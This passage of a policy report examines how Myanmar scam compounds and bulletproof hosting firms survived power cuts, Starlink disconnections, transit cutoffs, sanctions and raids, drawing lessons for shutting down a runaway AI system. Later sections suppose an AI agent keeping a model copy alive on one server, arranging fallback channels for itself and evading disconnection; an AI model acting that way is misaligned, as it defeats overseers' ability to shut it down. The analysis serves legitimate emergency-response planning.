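The compounds are fenced estates of offices and dormitories where workers defraud people abroad, mostly through fake romances and investments. *Myanmar scam cities booming despite crackdown* (Kua, Walsh and Lepetit-Chella, 2025), an investigation for the news agency AFP, reports about 27 compounds around the town of Myawaddy, along the river that forms the border. A senior Thai police official thought up to 100,000 people might work in such places. Many are victims of trafficking, and freed workers described regular beatings.

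Some of the fraud now relies on AI. AP's *Four days to make victims fall in love* describes software built on ChatGPT and Gemini that let one trafficked worker target about 50,000 people in a month. The compounds house people, phones and ordinary computers, but the models run in data centres elsewhere, so closing a compound would not shut down the models.

Two ethnic Karen militias control most of the land. The Karen National Army (KNA), formerly the Border Guard Force, is headquartered at Shwe Kokko, north of Myawaddy. The Democratic Karen Benevolent Army (DKBA) holds territory further south. Both began as rebels and now side with Myanmar's army, which seized power in 2021 and has been fighting a civil war since. Frontier Myanmar's *Myanmar's cyber-scam industry limps on amid regional crackdown* describes the Border Guard Force as under the army's command. The central authorities can negotiate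 with the militias and send in troops, but do not police the area day to day.

### Thailand's cut of February 2025

On 5 February 2025, Thailand's Provincial Electricity Authority cut power at five border points, which had together supplied 20.37 megawatts, according to RFA's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar's scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025). Thailand also cut off fuel and broadband supplies. China had been pressing for action since criminals lured a Chinese actor to Thailand and took him to a compound. Publicity about the case was frightening off Chinese tourists.

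The legal position was simpler than it was off Somalia, because Thai officials never left Thailand. Thailand's interior minister said the supply contract allowed it to cut off electricity on national security grounds (The Nation, *PEA cuts electricity to five Myanmar border areas*, 2025). Thailand also consulted Myanmar beforehand.

That night an RFA reporter filmed Shwe Kokko with its lights on. A militia officer explained that Thailand had been cutting the power on and off for months, so people already relied on generators and solar panels. The cut still had some effect. Khaosod English's *Thailand Sets Six-Month Timeline for Myanmar Border Power Cut, Begins Review* (2025) shows before-and-after photographs in which the town looks much darker, and The Nation's *Will Thailand successfully end call-centre gangs after utility cuts?* (2025) reports a 40 per cent drop in the town's electricity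 consumption. It is unclear how this drop was measured, since the town was by then generating its own power.

People without generators fared worse. The Nation's *Myawaddy in chaos after Thailand cuts power to Myanmar scam towns* (2025) reports that households, hospitals and businesses in Myawaddy were in turmoil the day after the cut, and that Thailand prepared to treat emergency patients on its side of the border.

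Tachileik, one of the towns affected, also bought electricity from Laos. On 7 February Laos said it would cut this supply from 30 to 13 megawatts, but even 13 megawatts was more than half of what Thailand had been sending to all five points. Thailand's interior minister said that whether Myanmar found power elsewhere was "no longer our concern".

Militias released around 7,000 workers in the following weeks. One of them told AFP that an armed group collected him on 12 February, a week after the cut. China, Thailand and Myanmar were also pressing the militias at the time, so the power cut alone does not explain the releases. If the Thai police estimate is right, more than nine in ten workers remained in the compounds.

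Construction resumed within weeks. C4ADS, an American non-profit that analyses conflict data, examined satellite images of 21 compounds in Myawaddy Township and found construction or expansion at 14 of them during 2025 (Kinetz, 2025, *Myanmar Declares a 'Zero Tolerance' Policy for Cyberscams*). Some compounds had added solar panels. AFP's images show at least five new ferry crossings for supplies from Thailand.

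### Satellite terminals, and what happened when SpaceX disabled them

The broadband cut pushed the compounds towards Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Starlink has no licence in Myanmar, and before February 2025 it had too little traffic to appear among the country's providers in estimates by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. It first appeared in late April, at number 56, and ranked first every day from 3 July to 1 October. AFP photographed nearly 80 dishes on a single roof in KK Park, one of the largest compounds.

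In October 2025 SpaceX announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres. This was more precise than the power cut, since SpaceX could switch off individual terminals without cutting a town's electricity or sending anyone into Myanmar. But it depended entirely on a private company. Prosecutors in California had warned SpaceX about the scammers in July 2024 and received no reply.

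Starlink's share of Myanmar's internet users fell from as much as 14 per cent in the summer to less than 7 per cent by 10 November, according to AFP's *Scam crackdown slashes Starlink connections in Myanmar* (2025). The decline began at the end of September, before the announcement, and AFP noted that SpaceX did not say when it had disconnected the terminals. The figures cover the whole country, including people not involved in fraud. Human Rights Myanmar warned that a sweeping shutdown would harm many of them, and thought widespread outages in October might be an early sign of this.

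The effect inside the compounds was partial. A worker at one site told Kinetz that three of its terminals had stopped but a fourth still worked. By mid-2026 Starlink was again the largest internet provider in Myanmar, according to AP. International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking charity, had by then identified 25 compounds that had appeared or grown considerably since October, at least 13 of which had used Starlink between March and June. The evidence comes from a sample of location data that phones send to advertisers, so the true number could be higher.

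American prosecutors, SpaceX and other companies acted against the scam networks again in May 2026, seizing terminals and shutting down servers. In August, Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails* reported that compounds south of Myawaddy had switched from Starlink to fibre-optic cable from the town, although Thailand said it had severed the cross-border lines. If the report is right, cutting off the satellite service worked there only until the compounds were connected by cable. The companies that carry the compounds' traffic onwards could also refuse it, as network companies have done with criminal hosting firms.

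### The raid on KK Park

Myanmar's state media announced on 20 October 2025 that the army had raided KK Park. Castanet's *Myanmar military raids major cybercrime center, detains over 2,000 people* gives the official figures: 2,198 people detained, 30 Starlink sets seized and more than 260 unregistered buildings found. Myanmar Witness, a project that verifies images from the country, also counted 30 devices in the army's photograph (*Reported explosions, shutdowns and the raid at KK Park*). But AFP had seen more than twice as many dishes on one roof.

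The official and independent demolition figures are harder to reconcile. Officials said they had demolished 413 buildings by 13 December and would clear the remaining 222. The Centre for Information Resilience, Myanmar Witness's parent organisation, found that the first wave of demolition had flattened 31 buildings and partly damaged at least 78. The two counts cover different periods, and officials may count a building as demolished when only its walls are broken. Even so, satellite images from 4 December showed most of the compound's buildings wholly or partly intact.

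The streets of KK Park were empty by then, and an analyst at International Justice Mission thought the operators could not restart there on the same scale. But only about 1,500 of the compound's estimated tens of thousands of workers had left through official channels in Thailand. One woman told Kinetz that her company had moved dozens of staff and their computers to a nearby compound to resume work as quickly as possible. AP reported that some phones active in KK Park shortly before the raid were active at a new site, Hpakalu, in January 2026.

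### Smaller sites, deeper in the hills

The authorities turned next to Shwe Kokko. State media said that by 8 November 2026 demolition teams had destroyed 90 per cent of the six-storey buildings used for gambling and fraud there, and 30 per cent of the five-storey ones. DVB's *Exodus in Karen State's Shwe Kokko as Chinese-run cyber scams relocate to* (2026) points out that state media gave no totals.

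Scam operators were already relocating, according to Karen News' *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure* (2026). In July, officials told the DKBA's leaders to break with the compounds on their land. Residents then saw operators arriving in Payathonzu, one of the towns where Thailand had cut the power in 2025. Hundreds of workers were building new compounds there around the clock, using generators.

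Other scam operators moved into the mountains. Karen News' *Global Crime Syndicates Cast a Dark Shadow Over Myanmar's Sacred Mount Mulayit* (2026) describes offices in tents and air-conditioned shipping containers, which they can take apart and move if anyone approaches. They use Starlink dishes, solar panels and generators, and store tens of thousands of gallons of fuel. By late November, syndicates were also moving into major cities, according to DVB's *Myanmar authorities scrutinize foreigners in Yangon as scam syndicates shift to major* (2026).

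Much of the reporting from 2026 relies on anonymous residents. The satellite images and phone data support the general picture of dispersal, but not every reported move. The pattern resembles the one in Abkhazia, where raids on large cryptocurrency mines left thousands of machines in private homes.

### Unable or complicit

Myanmar's authorities blame the scam compounds on foreign criminal networks that have settled in lawless borderlands under insurgent control. After the KK Park raid, the army's spokesman accused leaders of the Karen National Union (KNU), a rebel group, of involvement, which the KNU denies. In December 2025 the government set up a task force to enforce "zero tolerance". A C4ADS analyst attributed the compounds' growth to the junta's "inability" to control the industry.

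In the case of KK Park, the US has instead accused the army's allies. The Treasury sanctioned the KNA in May 2025, saying it guarded the compound and leased land to the syndicates. It sanctioned the DKBA that November and the group's commander a year later. According to AFP's *US sanctions Myanmar armed group leader over scam links*, the Treasury accused DKBA members of taking part in violence against trafficked workers. No court has tested these accusations, and both militias have repeatedly denied protecting the compounds.

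DVB, citing residents, reports that soldiers and members of both militias collected at least 100,000 baht (about $3,000) for each Chinese national travelling from Shwe Kokko to Payathonzu. If this is true, people at the checkpoints profited and the army is directly implicated, but it does not show that anyone in the capital approved.

How the army conducted its raids also raised suspicion. Jason Tower, of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, told Kinetz that the action at KK Park was meant to relieve American and Chinese pressure while the business continued. State television showed a steamroller crushing computers, though a state newspaper insisted that the army had collected all the evidence properly. A month later the KNU stormed another compound, Shunda Park, and gave Thai investigators 604 phones, computers and other items. The KNU had an obvious interest in looking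 better than the army, its enemy.

The raid is the best evidence that the army was able to act at KK Park. It entered the compound, stayed for weeks and brought in heavy machinery, and nothing suggests that it could not have done so a year earlier. More likely, it held back to avoid offending a militia that it needs in the war, which would make it unwilling rather than unable. It is less certain whether the army was able to act in the DKBA's territory, because officials did order the compounds closed, and the army was fighting Karen rebels nearby. One sign of feigned inability is protecting the operators, and there is good evidence that the militias did this but much less that the central government did.

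### How long a data centre would last on generators

A scam compound is easy to run on generators because laptops, lights and air conditioning need little power, but a large AI data centre needs much more. The table uses assumed values of about 4 kilowatt-hours per litre for a big diesel generator and 50,000 US gallons for the site's stored fuel, a quantity in the range reported from Mount Mulayit. The loads in the first and last rows are illustrative.

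| Load | Diesel needed per day | How long 50,000 gallons last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt, a modest compound | 6,000 litres | about 32 days |
| 20.37 megawatts, Thailand's whole supply to the five points | 122,000 litres | about 37 hours |
| 100 megawatts, a large data centre | 600,000 litres | less than 8 hours |

The data centre would need about 20 road tankers of fuel a day, each carrying 30,000 litres. Smugglers could hardly hide that traffic, and whoever controlled the road could stop it. Cutting grid power and fuel could therefore shut down a large site within hours or days without anyone entering the building, provided the site had no gas pipeline or power station of its own and no other neighbouring country was willing to supply it.

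The operator could still switch off most of the machines and save the fuel for a few. The same 50,000 gallons could run a single AI server drawing 10 kilowatts for years. One server might be enough to keep a copy of a model running, and a satellite dish would give an AI agent enough bandwidth to send commands to computers elsewhere. Cutting power from outside would probably work no better against a system that small than it did in Shwe Kokko, and the town's hospital would lose electricity before the server did.

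## Bulletproof hosting: disconnecting a host through its network suppliers

A bulletproof host is a company that rents out servers and promises to ignore complaints and police requests. Its customers use the servers for phishing, ransomware and other crimes. When the state where the servers are located does nothing, outsiders can still try to cut the host's internet connection. Like Thailand's supply cuts on the Myanmar border, this is done from outside the state, but it leaves the electricity on, and the company that cuts the connection can be on another continent.

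### How a host reaches the internet

Every server that the public can reach has a numerical address. Hosts obtain addresses in blocks, and most networks will not accept a route to a block of fewer than 256. Five regional registries hand out the blocks and keep a public record of who holds them. The RIPE NCC, a Dutch association, is the registry for Europe and the Middle East. Holders can lease their blocks to others, so the record does not always show who is using an address.

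A network that chooses its own routes is called an autonomous system, and a registry gives it a number (ASN) that identifies it in route announcements. A small host, like the internet providers in Kherson, depends on one or more transit providers to pass on the announcements of its address blocks and carry its traffic.

Suppose a host uses the address block 203.0.113.0/24 (a range reserved for examples) and has two transit providers, A and B. The table shows which routes to the host a distant network receives as the host loses both providers and finds a third.

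| Event | Paths to the host | Can outsiders reach 203.0.113.7? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Through A or through B | Yes |
| A drops the host | Through B | Yes, usually after a short interruption |
| B drops it too | None | No, because routers discard the traffic |
| The host signs a contract with C | Through C | Yes, at the same address |

In the third row, the server is still running, and machines in the same building can still exchange data. In the last row, the address has not changed, so any program that used that address can reach the server again without an update. Disconnection therefore lasts only as long as every possible supplier refuses the customer.

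The registry's power is less direct because it carries no traffic. It can withdraw a network's number, but the host stays online until transit providers notice and act. American, British and other agencies warned in a joint advisory of November 2025, cited in Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals*, that such hosts can get a new number in two to five business days and move the same addresses to it. The security company Silent Push counted 50 bulletproof hosts that had lost their numbers in twelve months.

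Some hosts change autonomous system numbers before anyone takes action. Intrinsec's *BtHoster* (2025) traces several small autonomous systems that were attacking the company's decoy servers to a single host. The host had created these systems to escape blocklists, the lists of addresses and networks that other companies refuse traffic from.

Anyone can use public routing data to see which companies carry a host's traffic, but finding the host's machines is harder. OmegaTech, a network linked to the host Virtualine, gave Seychelles as its place of registration, though ConnectWise's *OmegaTech* says this offers limited insight. When police moved against Virtualine, they found dozens of its servers in the Dutch province of Limburg. A small state can therefore receive complaints about a server that has never been on its territory.

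### McColo and the spam that came back

McColo was a hosting company with servers in San Jose, California. Its customers included the operators of several of the largest botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The operators used servers at McColo to control what spam the hijacked computers sent from homes and offices around the world.

Brian Krebs, then a reporter at *The Washington Post*, spent about four months collecting evidence from security researchers and showed it to McColo's two main transit providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Both cut McColo off on 11 November 2008, without an order from a court or regulator. Hurricane Electric told the newspaper that it had acted within an hour of looking into the complaint.

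Spam fell at once. Google, which ran a large email-filtering service called Postini, measured a drop of about 70 per cent, and other companies' estimates ranged from about half to three-quarters. According to Google, spam volume was back to its earlier level by the second half of March 2009, roughly four months later.

Users may have noticed less of a difference than these figures suggest. In *How Much Did Shutting Down McColo Help?* (2009), Richard Clayton, a security researcher at Cambridge, examined a British internet provider's email records and found that the spam that disappeared was mostly of a kind that blocklists already caught.

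McColo also came back briefly, much as in the last row of the table. On 15 November it reconnected through a reseller of the Swedish carrier TeliaSonera, which cut it off again within about a day. In that time, the operators of the Rustock botnet directed their hijacked computers to new servers in Russia.

Another botnet, Srizbi, could recover without McColo. When its programs lost contact with their operators, they generated a series of new domain names and checked them for instructions. FireEye, a security company, worked out how the names were generated and registered them before the criminals could, but it stopped after about two weeks because of the cost. The operators registered the next names and regained control in late November. Throughout that time, hundreds of thousands of infected computers had kept running and checking for instructions.

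The United States could have raided McColo but did not, at least not publicly, so the case is not evidence about host states that are unable to act. It does show that a reporter's evidence can be enough to get a host disconnected when the host has only two suppliers and both are willing to act. A government can also compel suppliers. In June 2009, the US Federal Trade Commission obtained a court order that forced companies supplying 3FN, another host in California, to disconnect it.

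### Stark Industries and the company that took over its servers

Stark Industries Solutions began business on 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. It became a large source of attacks that flood European websites with traffic until they fail, and it supplied internet addresses to hackers who wanted to hide their location. On 20 May 2025 the European Union sanctioned Stark and the two Moldovan brothers behind it, making it illegal for anyone in the EU to provide them with money or other economic resources.

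The brothers' company had provided one of Stark's two main connections to the internet. KrebsOnSecurity's *Netherlands Seizes 800 Servers, Arrests 2 for Aiding Cyberattacks* (2026) points out that the EU did not sanction the provider of the other, a Dutch company called MIRhosting. News of the sanctions also leaked nearly two weeks early. In that time, according to the article, Stark's network assets passed to a new brand under another Dutch company, WorkTitans, which got its internet connection only from MIRhosting.

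Two kinds of technical evidence indicate that little had changed except the name. webhosting.today (2026) reports that researchers matched connection fingerprints, which record small details of how a machine opens a connection, under the old and new network numbers. The site says the match confirms that the hardware was the same, which is a little too strong, since different machines with identical software settings can have the same fingerprint. Tech Times cites an analysis by GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning and attacks, which described a "seamless migration" of malicious activity from Stark's network to WorkTitans between August and November 2025, months after the assets had moved.

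The FIOD, the Dutch financial crime agency, reached a similar conclusion. It said that a considerable part of Stark's technical infrastructure had gone to a new Dutch company that was a front for the sanctioned parties, and that a second Dutch company kept the servers online. On 18 May 2026, two days before the first anniversary of the sanctions, the agency arrested two men on suspicion of violating the sanctions law, according to its statement, reposted in Blik op Nieuws' *FIOD houdt twee verdachten aan wegens overtreding sanctiewetgeving*. It also searched three business premises and two data centres and seized more than 800 servers.

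Andrey Nesterenko, MIRhosting's owner and one of the two men, denies evading sanctions. He told KrebsOnSecurity that the hardware and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the sanctions appeared. That fits Krebs's dates, so he and Krebs disagree mainly about the motive. The leak gave the brothers a reason to hurry, because a listing freezes the target's assets, which the RIPE NCC takes to include address registrations. A block of addresses transferred the day before a listing is not frozen.

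The newspaper *de Volkskrant*, cited by KrebsOnSecurity, found that pro-Russian attackers who targeted Danish authorities in the week of the November 2025 municipal elections used the networks of WorkTitans and MIRhosting more than any others. MIRhosting replied that it had seen no unusual traffic and received no complaints, but it paused its services to WorkTitans while it investigated. MIRhosting was WorkTitans' only supplier, so it could have disconnected WorkTitans at any time in the previous year, and the Dutch government could have looked for a legal way to force it to. Judging by what other hosts have done, WorkTitans would probably have found a new supplier within days, whereas the seizure was harder to undo.

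### Virtualine after the FBI took its domain

Virtualine shows how much of a bulletproof hosting business can survive even when police in several countries act together. The US Department of Justice announced on 27 October 2026 that a court had allowed the seizure of virtualine.net, the company's main website (*“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation*, 2026). According to prosecutors, Virtualine had kept a forum selling sexual images of children online despite notices from police in Germany, Canada and Australia. In March it had begun to offer an extra service to customers whose servers attracted an official request, in which it would move them to "another shell company not affiliated with Virtualine" and switch the server back on.

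A domain name is a label that directories translate into an address. The FBI's seizure of virtualine.net closed the website where the company sold its services but did not affect its customers' servers, which had their own addresses and usually their own names. The prosecutors said in the announcement that Virtualine was hosting a second site for the forum "to this day".

A Dutch police cybercrime team seized dozens of servers from a bulletproof host and obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, according to a police statement reposted in Blik op Nieuws' *Internationale politieactie tegen bulletproof hoster*. The statement does not name the host, but Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline* identifies it as Virtualine and adds that the seizure took hundreds of virtual servers offline. One physical machine can run many virtual servers, each rented to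 a different customer. German police and the FBI acted at the same time against the suspects, their cryptocurrency and other infrastructure.

Within hours, Virtualine had posted an open letter on another domain, disputing the allegations and saying it could rebrand and build a new website, perhaps in a day. Silent Push found that parts of OmegaTech's network remained reachable, but few measuring points around the world still detected a path to the network. Silent Push regards this as a sign of serious trouble. TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments, cautioned that the authorities had disrupted Virtualine without shutting it down, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026).

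OmegaTech succeeded Railnet, another known bulletproof host. Silent Push began tracking OmegaTech on 11 February 2026, when it saw infrastructure moving there from Railnet. According to *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026), the Justice Department had not named Virtualine's operators or charged anyone as of late October. The people who built OmegaTech are therefore presumably free to set up another host.

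In June 2026 authorities and Microsoft dismantled servers belonging to StealC, a program that steals passwords. Someone rebuilt the network, investigators traced it to Virtualine, which was hosting it, and police took down more than 100 servers in November (Martin, 2026, *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*). Police made no arrests that time either.

### How long takedowns last

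Researchers have measured the effect of takedowns most carefully for booters, websites that sell traffic-flooding attacks for a few tens of dollars a month. The attacks leave traces that outsiders can count, so researchers can see a drop in attacks within days.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) analysed five years of attack data with a statistical model that separated the effect of police action from seasons and trends. Takedowns of single booters reduced attacks significantly but briefly, while broader action reduced them for longer. When the forum HackForums closed its market for booters, attacks fell for 13 weeks. An FBI operation in December 2018, which combined takedowns with arrests, reduced attacks by a third for at least 10 weeks.

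*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) examines a larger campaign, in which police in several countries seized booters' domains in two waves, beginning in December 2022. Over half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, in a median of one day, as did all of those seized in the second, in a median of two days. But the sites that returned under new names lost 80 to 90 per cent of their visitors, and some operators left the market. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent, the second had little effect, and no reduction lasted longer than six weeks.

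| Action | Measured effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Two transit providers cut off McColo, 2008 | Spam down about 70 per cent | About 4 months |
| HackForums closes its booter market, 2016 | Fewer attacks | 13 weeks |
| FBI takedowns and arrests, 2018 | Attacks down by a third | At least 10 weeks |
| First wave of booter seizures, 2022 | Attacks down 20 to 40 per cent | At most 6 weeks |
| EU sanctions on Stark, 2025 | No significant interruption, according to GreyNoise | – |
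| First action against StealC, 2026 | Hundreds of servers and domains dismantled, counting other malware | Rebuilt within 5 months |

The figures measure criminal activity, not the survival of particular hosts. McColo never recovered as a business, but its customers moved elsewhere. For a government worried about one AI system, disconnecting the host may be enough if the system exists only on those machines. If the operator has a backup elsewhere, the system could return, probably in less than the four months in the McColo case, because copying a model takes less effort than rebuilding a botnet.

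Booters are also easy to restart, since a seized domain is cheap to replace and the equipment may be untouched. Accelerators are expensive and scarce, so an operator who loses 800 servers full of them will find it harder to restart than one who loses 800 ordinary servers, though renting is always possible.

Demand is the most common explanation for these recoveries. According to Martin, the security company Intel 471 reported in August 2026 that earlier disruptions had driven customers to newer hosts, often run by former resellers. The market had split into smaller pieces without shrinking. A single runaway AI system would not have this kind of customer demand, but a criminal group that rents out AI agents would.

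### When the host state does nothing

The case of Media Land, a Russian host, shows how little foreign courts can do by themselves. American prosecutors indicted three of its alleged operators in December 2024 and blamed its criminal customers for $62 million in losses to 44 victims. A Justice Department official quoted in The Record said the men had worked from an "overseas safe haven". Russia had no obligation to search Media Land's premises, and the indictment did not disconnect any servers.

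A host in such a country may still depend on suppliers elsewhere. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* found that one German company, aurologic, provided transit or data-centre services to an unusual number of criminal-friendly hosts. They included Virtualine, Railnet and Aeza Group, a Russian host that the United States had sanctioned in July 2025. Public routing data and Recorded Future's own threat intelligence show whose traffic aurologic carried, but not whether aurologic knew what those customers were doing.

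Germany could in principle act against such a supplier without Russia's help or permission, because the router that stops forwarding the traffic is in Germany and nobody touches a machine in Russia. This is the main legal advantage over a remote shutdown, which most states would probably regard as a breach of the host state's sovereignty if done without its consent. Even a government that objects to any unauthorised access to its computers would find it hard to argue that refusing a contract counts as such access.

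The difficulty is getting every supplier to refuse the host. American sanctions give a German carrier a reason to drop a customer but do not necessarily oblige it to. After the sanctions on Aeza, Silent Push saw the group's addresses move to a network with a new number, which it thought was either a rebrand or a handover to close associates. A sanctions list that names only companies will always be out of date if the host can create new ones, so it would be better to name the address blocks as well and update the list every few days.

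If the host buys transit from a big national carrier, such as Russia's Rostelecom, foreign networks cannot drop the carrier without cutting off millions of people. They can refuse to deliver traffic to or from one block of IP addresses, but this protects only their own customers. A government could order all its country's providers to discard that traffic within hours, which would stop direct connections between the host and the country's hospitals. The attacker could still relay the traffic through a third country.

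Some bulletproof hosts have no network of their own to disconnect. One was MaxiDed, whose records Dutch police seized in 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian et al., 2019) analysed those records. MaxiDed was mostly a marketplace where merchants resold servers from hundreds of ordinary hosting companies, so if one company expelled a customer, the merchant could find him a server at another. The study found few points in this supply chain where outside pressure would work. It also found that profit margins were very thin, and suggested that even slightly higher costs might make the business unsustainable. Repeated disconnections may raise a criminal host's costs enough to do this, even if each lasts only a few days. They would have less effect on a state-backed host or an AI company with wealthy investors.

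### Customers who did nothing wrong

Disconnection is imprecise because most networks ignore route announcements for blocks of fewer than 256 addresses, so a transit provider that withdraws a route takes down everyone in the block. Providers can also discard traffic to a single address, but this works only if every provider that serves the host does it. Even then, dozens of customers may share the machine at that address.

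Seizure can be worse for customers than disconnection because it also takes their data. After the Dutch raids in May 2026, customers of the WorkTitans brand received a message saying that the data on their servers was lost and could not be recovered. Nesterenko complained that closing a legitimate company would not stop cybercrime but would "harm many people who have done nothing wrong". He has an obvious interest in saying this, but it may be partly true, since Stark was a large general hosting business and nobody has published a count of its lawful customers.

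The share of lawful customers probably varies widely between hosts. Virtualine advertised for criminals on criminal forums, and the Dutch police treat its 3,000 customers as suspects. TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service* notes that hosts which resist official pressure can also serve people in countries with heavy censorship, or website owners who need to hide their identity.

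A dispute in Amsterdam in October 2026 shows how quickly a seizure can lose the industry's trust. At the request of the United States, Dutch police took a server belonging to Autistici/Inventati, an Italian internet provider. CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider’s Server at US Request* links the case to US terrorism sanctions and to worries about European infrastructure's exposure to US law. Three days later, the Dutch cloud and internet industry demanded an explanation from the police, according to Nieuws.nl's *Cloudsector eist uitleg over voor VS in beslag genomen server* (2026). Governments need this industry's cooperation if they want data centres to respond when called in an AI emergency.

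Private disconnection raises a similar objection, because Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric judged McColo on a journalist's evidence and without a hearing. Few people regretted the result, but the two companies could have disconnected an unpopular newspaper just as easily. The argument for letting them act is that a transit contract is voluntary and a court would have taken weeks. One compromise would let the provider disconnect first and require a judge to review the decision within days, with compensation for customers who lose service by mistake. The provider would also need protection from lawsuits, or it would hesitate when speed matters.

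### Why the raids were in the Netherlands

Much of the hardware that police have recently seized from bulletproof hosts was in the Netherlands. Dutch police seized 127 servers from the sanctioned host Zservers in February 2025. In November that year they took thousands more from a host that had appeared in over 80 investigations since 2022, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Thousands of servers seized in massive cybercrime investigation* (2025). The raids on WorkTitans and Virtualine followed in 2026. The country has an exceptional number of data centres, which attracts both criminal and legitimate hosts.

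The Netherlands also has investigative and legal resources that a weak host state lacks. Its regional police forces have cybercrime teams. Investigators knew which racks in a shared data hall belonged to the suspects. Under the sanctions law, the FIOD could bring a charge without proving who had carried out each attack. The police could then remove hundreds of servers and had specialists to examine them.

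Even so, the power to act is divided. The Dutch consumer and market authority has a supervisory role under the EU's rules for online services but cannot order anyone to remove illegal content, according to a parliamentary paper in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official publications portal. That power belongs to the public prosecutor and to a separate authority for terrorist and child abuse material. The prosecutor and the police prefer to start with an ordinary request to the company to remove the content. Even a well-organised state has to work out in advance who may order what, and a state without a suitable law would have to do so during the emergency.

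Unlike disconnection, a raid stops the machines and gives police the disks and records, which may lead to copies elsewhere. But police must be able to enter the building, and they can't if the government has lost control of the area. INTERPOL's joint operations can help weaker police forces with skills, but not with getting past a militia.

### An AI system without a connection

If transit providers cut off an AI system as they did McColo, it could not attack a hospital in another city, copy itself to a foreign server or receive new instructions from abroad. It would keep running, however, and could continue any work that needed no outside data, such as training or planning. The company renting the servers would also lose remote access, so if it is abroad and cooperative, it should get the chance to shut the system down properly before the providers cut the connection.

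An operator could program an agent to look for another channel when the main one fails, as Srizbi's fallback rule did, and an agent might conceivably arrange this for itself. Anyone cutting the transit links would therefore also have to look for satellite dishes, mobile modems and private lines to neighbouring buildings, which may not appear in public routing data.

The comparison with bulletproof hosts works best for a small company that rents out a few racks of accelerators and connects to the internet through one or two transit providers. It works poorly for large cloud companies, whose networks exchange traffic directly with hundreds of others and share addresses among thousands of customers. No group of suppliers could disconnect such a network without causing the kind of damage they were trying to prevent. The practical way to disconnect a single tenant is to ask the cloud company to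 isolate the tenant's machines from inside its network.

A disconnected host also looks the same over the internet whether its machines are on or off. The routing data would show only that the path had disappeared, but a government might still report that it had dealt with the system. Somebody would have to read the electricity meter or go into the building to find out whether anything was still running.

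## Malaysia and Kenya: data-centre growth and the power to order a shutdown

Like the Netherlands, Malaysia and Kenya have recognised governments whose police can reach the districts where their data centres are. If either government failed to shut down an AI system, the likely cause would be a gap in its law or technical skill. Both governments want more data centres, which gives them a reason not to search thoroughly for such gaps.

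### Who runs Johor's data centres

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, had almost no data-centre capacity in 2020. In the first half of 2026 it had 1,110 megawatts in operation, 602 under construction and 2,486 planned, according to figures from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield reported in *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026). The operating capacity is more than fifty times what Thailand had been supplying to the five border points in Myanmar. AMRO, an economic research office that serves East and South-East Asian governments, put the whole country's capacity at 860 to 1,000 megawatts at the end of 2025 and expects it to reach 3,000 to 4,000 by 2029 (*Data Center Boom in Malaysia*, 2026).

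Estimates of data-centre capacity under construction in Johor differ widely. *Malaysia's data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026* (Ong, 2026) reports that the consultancy JLL counted 1,800 megawatts under construction in April in the state capital, Johor Bahru. That is three times Cushman & Wakefield's figure for the whole state.

The state government has its own list of working sites. The Straits Times' *Johor won't sacrifice people's well-being for data centre investments* (2026) reports that the chief minister told the state assembly in November 2026 that 19 data centres were operating, and that their approved water supply came to about 1.05 per cent of the state's treated water. The law firm Pinsent Masons counts 76 in Johor, including planned ones. Unlike Georgia, which could not find the cryptocurrency mines in Abkhazia, Johor's officials know where the buildings are, though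 they may not know which machines inside belong to which tenant.

Many of the operators are foreign. Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) names China's ZDATA, Japan's NTT and Bridge Data Centres, which is backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital. AMRO notes that Malaysia attracts both American and Chinese investors because it is neutral between the two countries.

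AMRO estimates that most data centres create only 30 to 50 permanent jobs once they are running. Skilled staff are scarce, partly because many Malaysians leave to work in Singapore, and sites in Johor sometimes need outside workers for urgent support. If a Malaysian official called at night, the engineer who knew how to isolate a tenant might therefore be across the border.

Closing a whole building instead would hurt its other customers more than usual. TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* puts Johor's vacancy rate at 0.7 per cent, or about 8 megawatts of operating capacity. Tenants of a closed 100-megawatt site would find almost no space elsewhere in Johor.

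### What Johor checks before it approves a site

Since April 2024, a committee in the Malaysian state of Johor has examined each proposed data centre before the developer can apply for planning permission. The committee includes technical agencies from the state and federal governments and considers water, electricity and location, according to Malay Mail's *How Johor vets data centres* (2026). A data centre must use water at least as efficiently as Singapore requires, but the committee can still refuse it if the area is short of water.

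The committee or its partner agencies rejected about 30 per cent of the applications submitted between June and October 2024, according to AMRO, mostly because operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. In late 2025 Johor banned two categories of data centre that could use up to 50 million litres of water a day. CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’* reports that the federal government had for about two years favoured AI by rejecting applications unrelated to it.

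State and federal accounts of this policy do not always match. A member of parliament asked how much investment Malaysia stood to lose because Johor had deferred new data centres until 2027 over water shortages. Malay Mail's *Malaysia sees no data centre delays despite Johor’s water‑supply pause, says Miti* (2026) reports that the federal investment ministry replied that no data-centre investment had been deferred because of water as of January 2026. The ministry may have been counting only projects that already had approval. In an emergency, though, the two governments would need to agree quickly on who was in charge.

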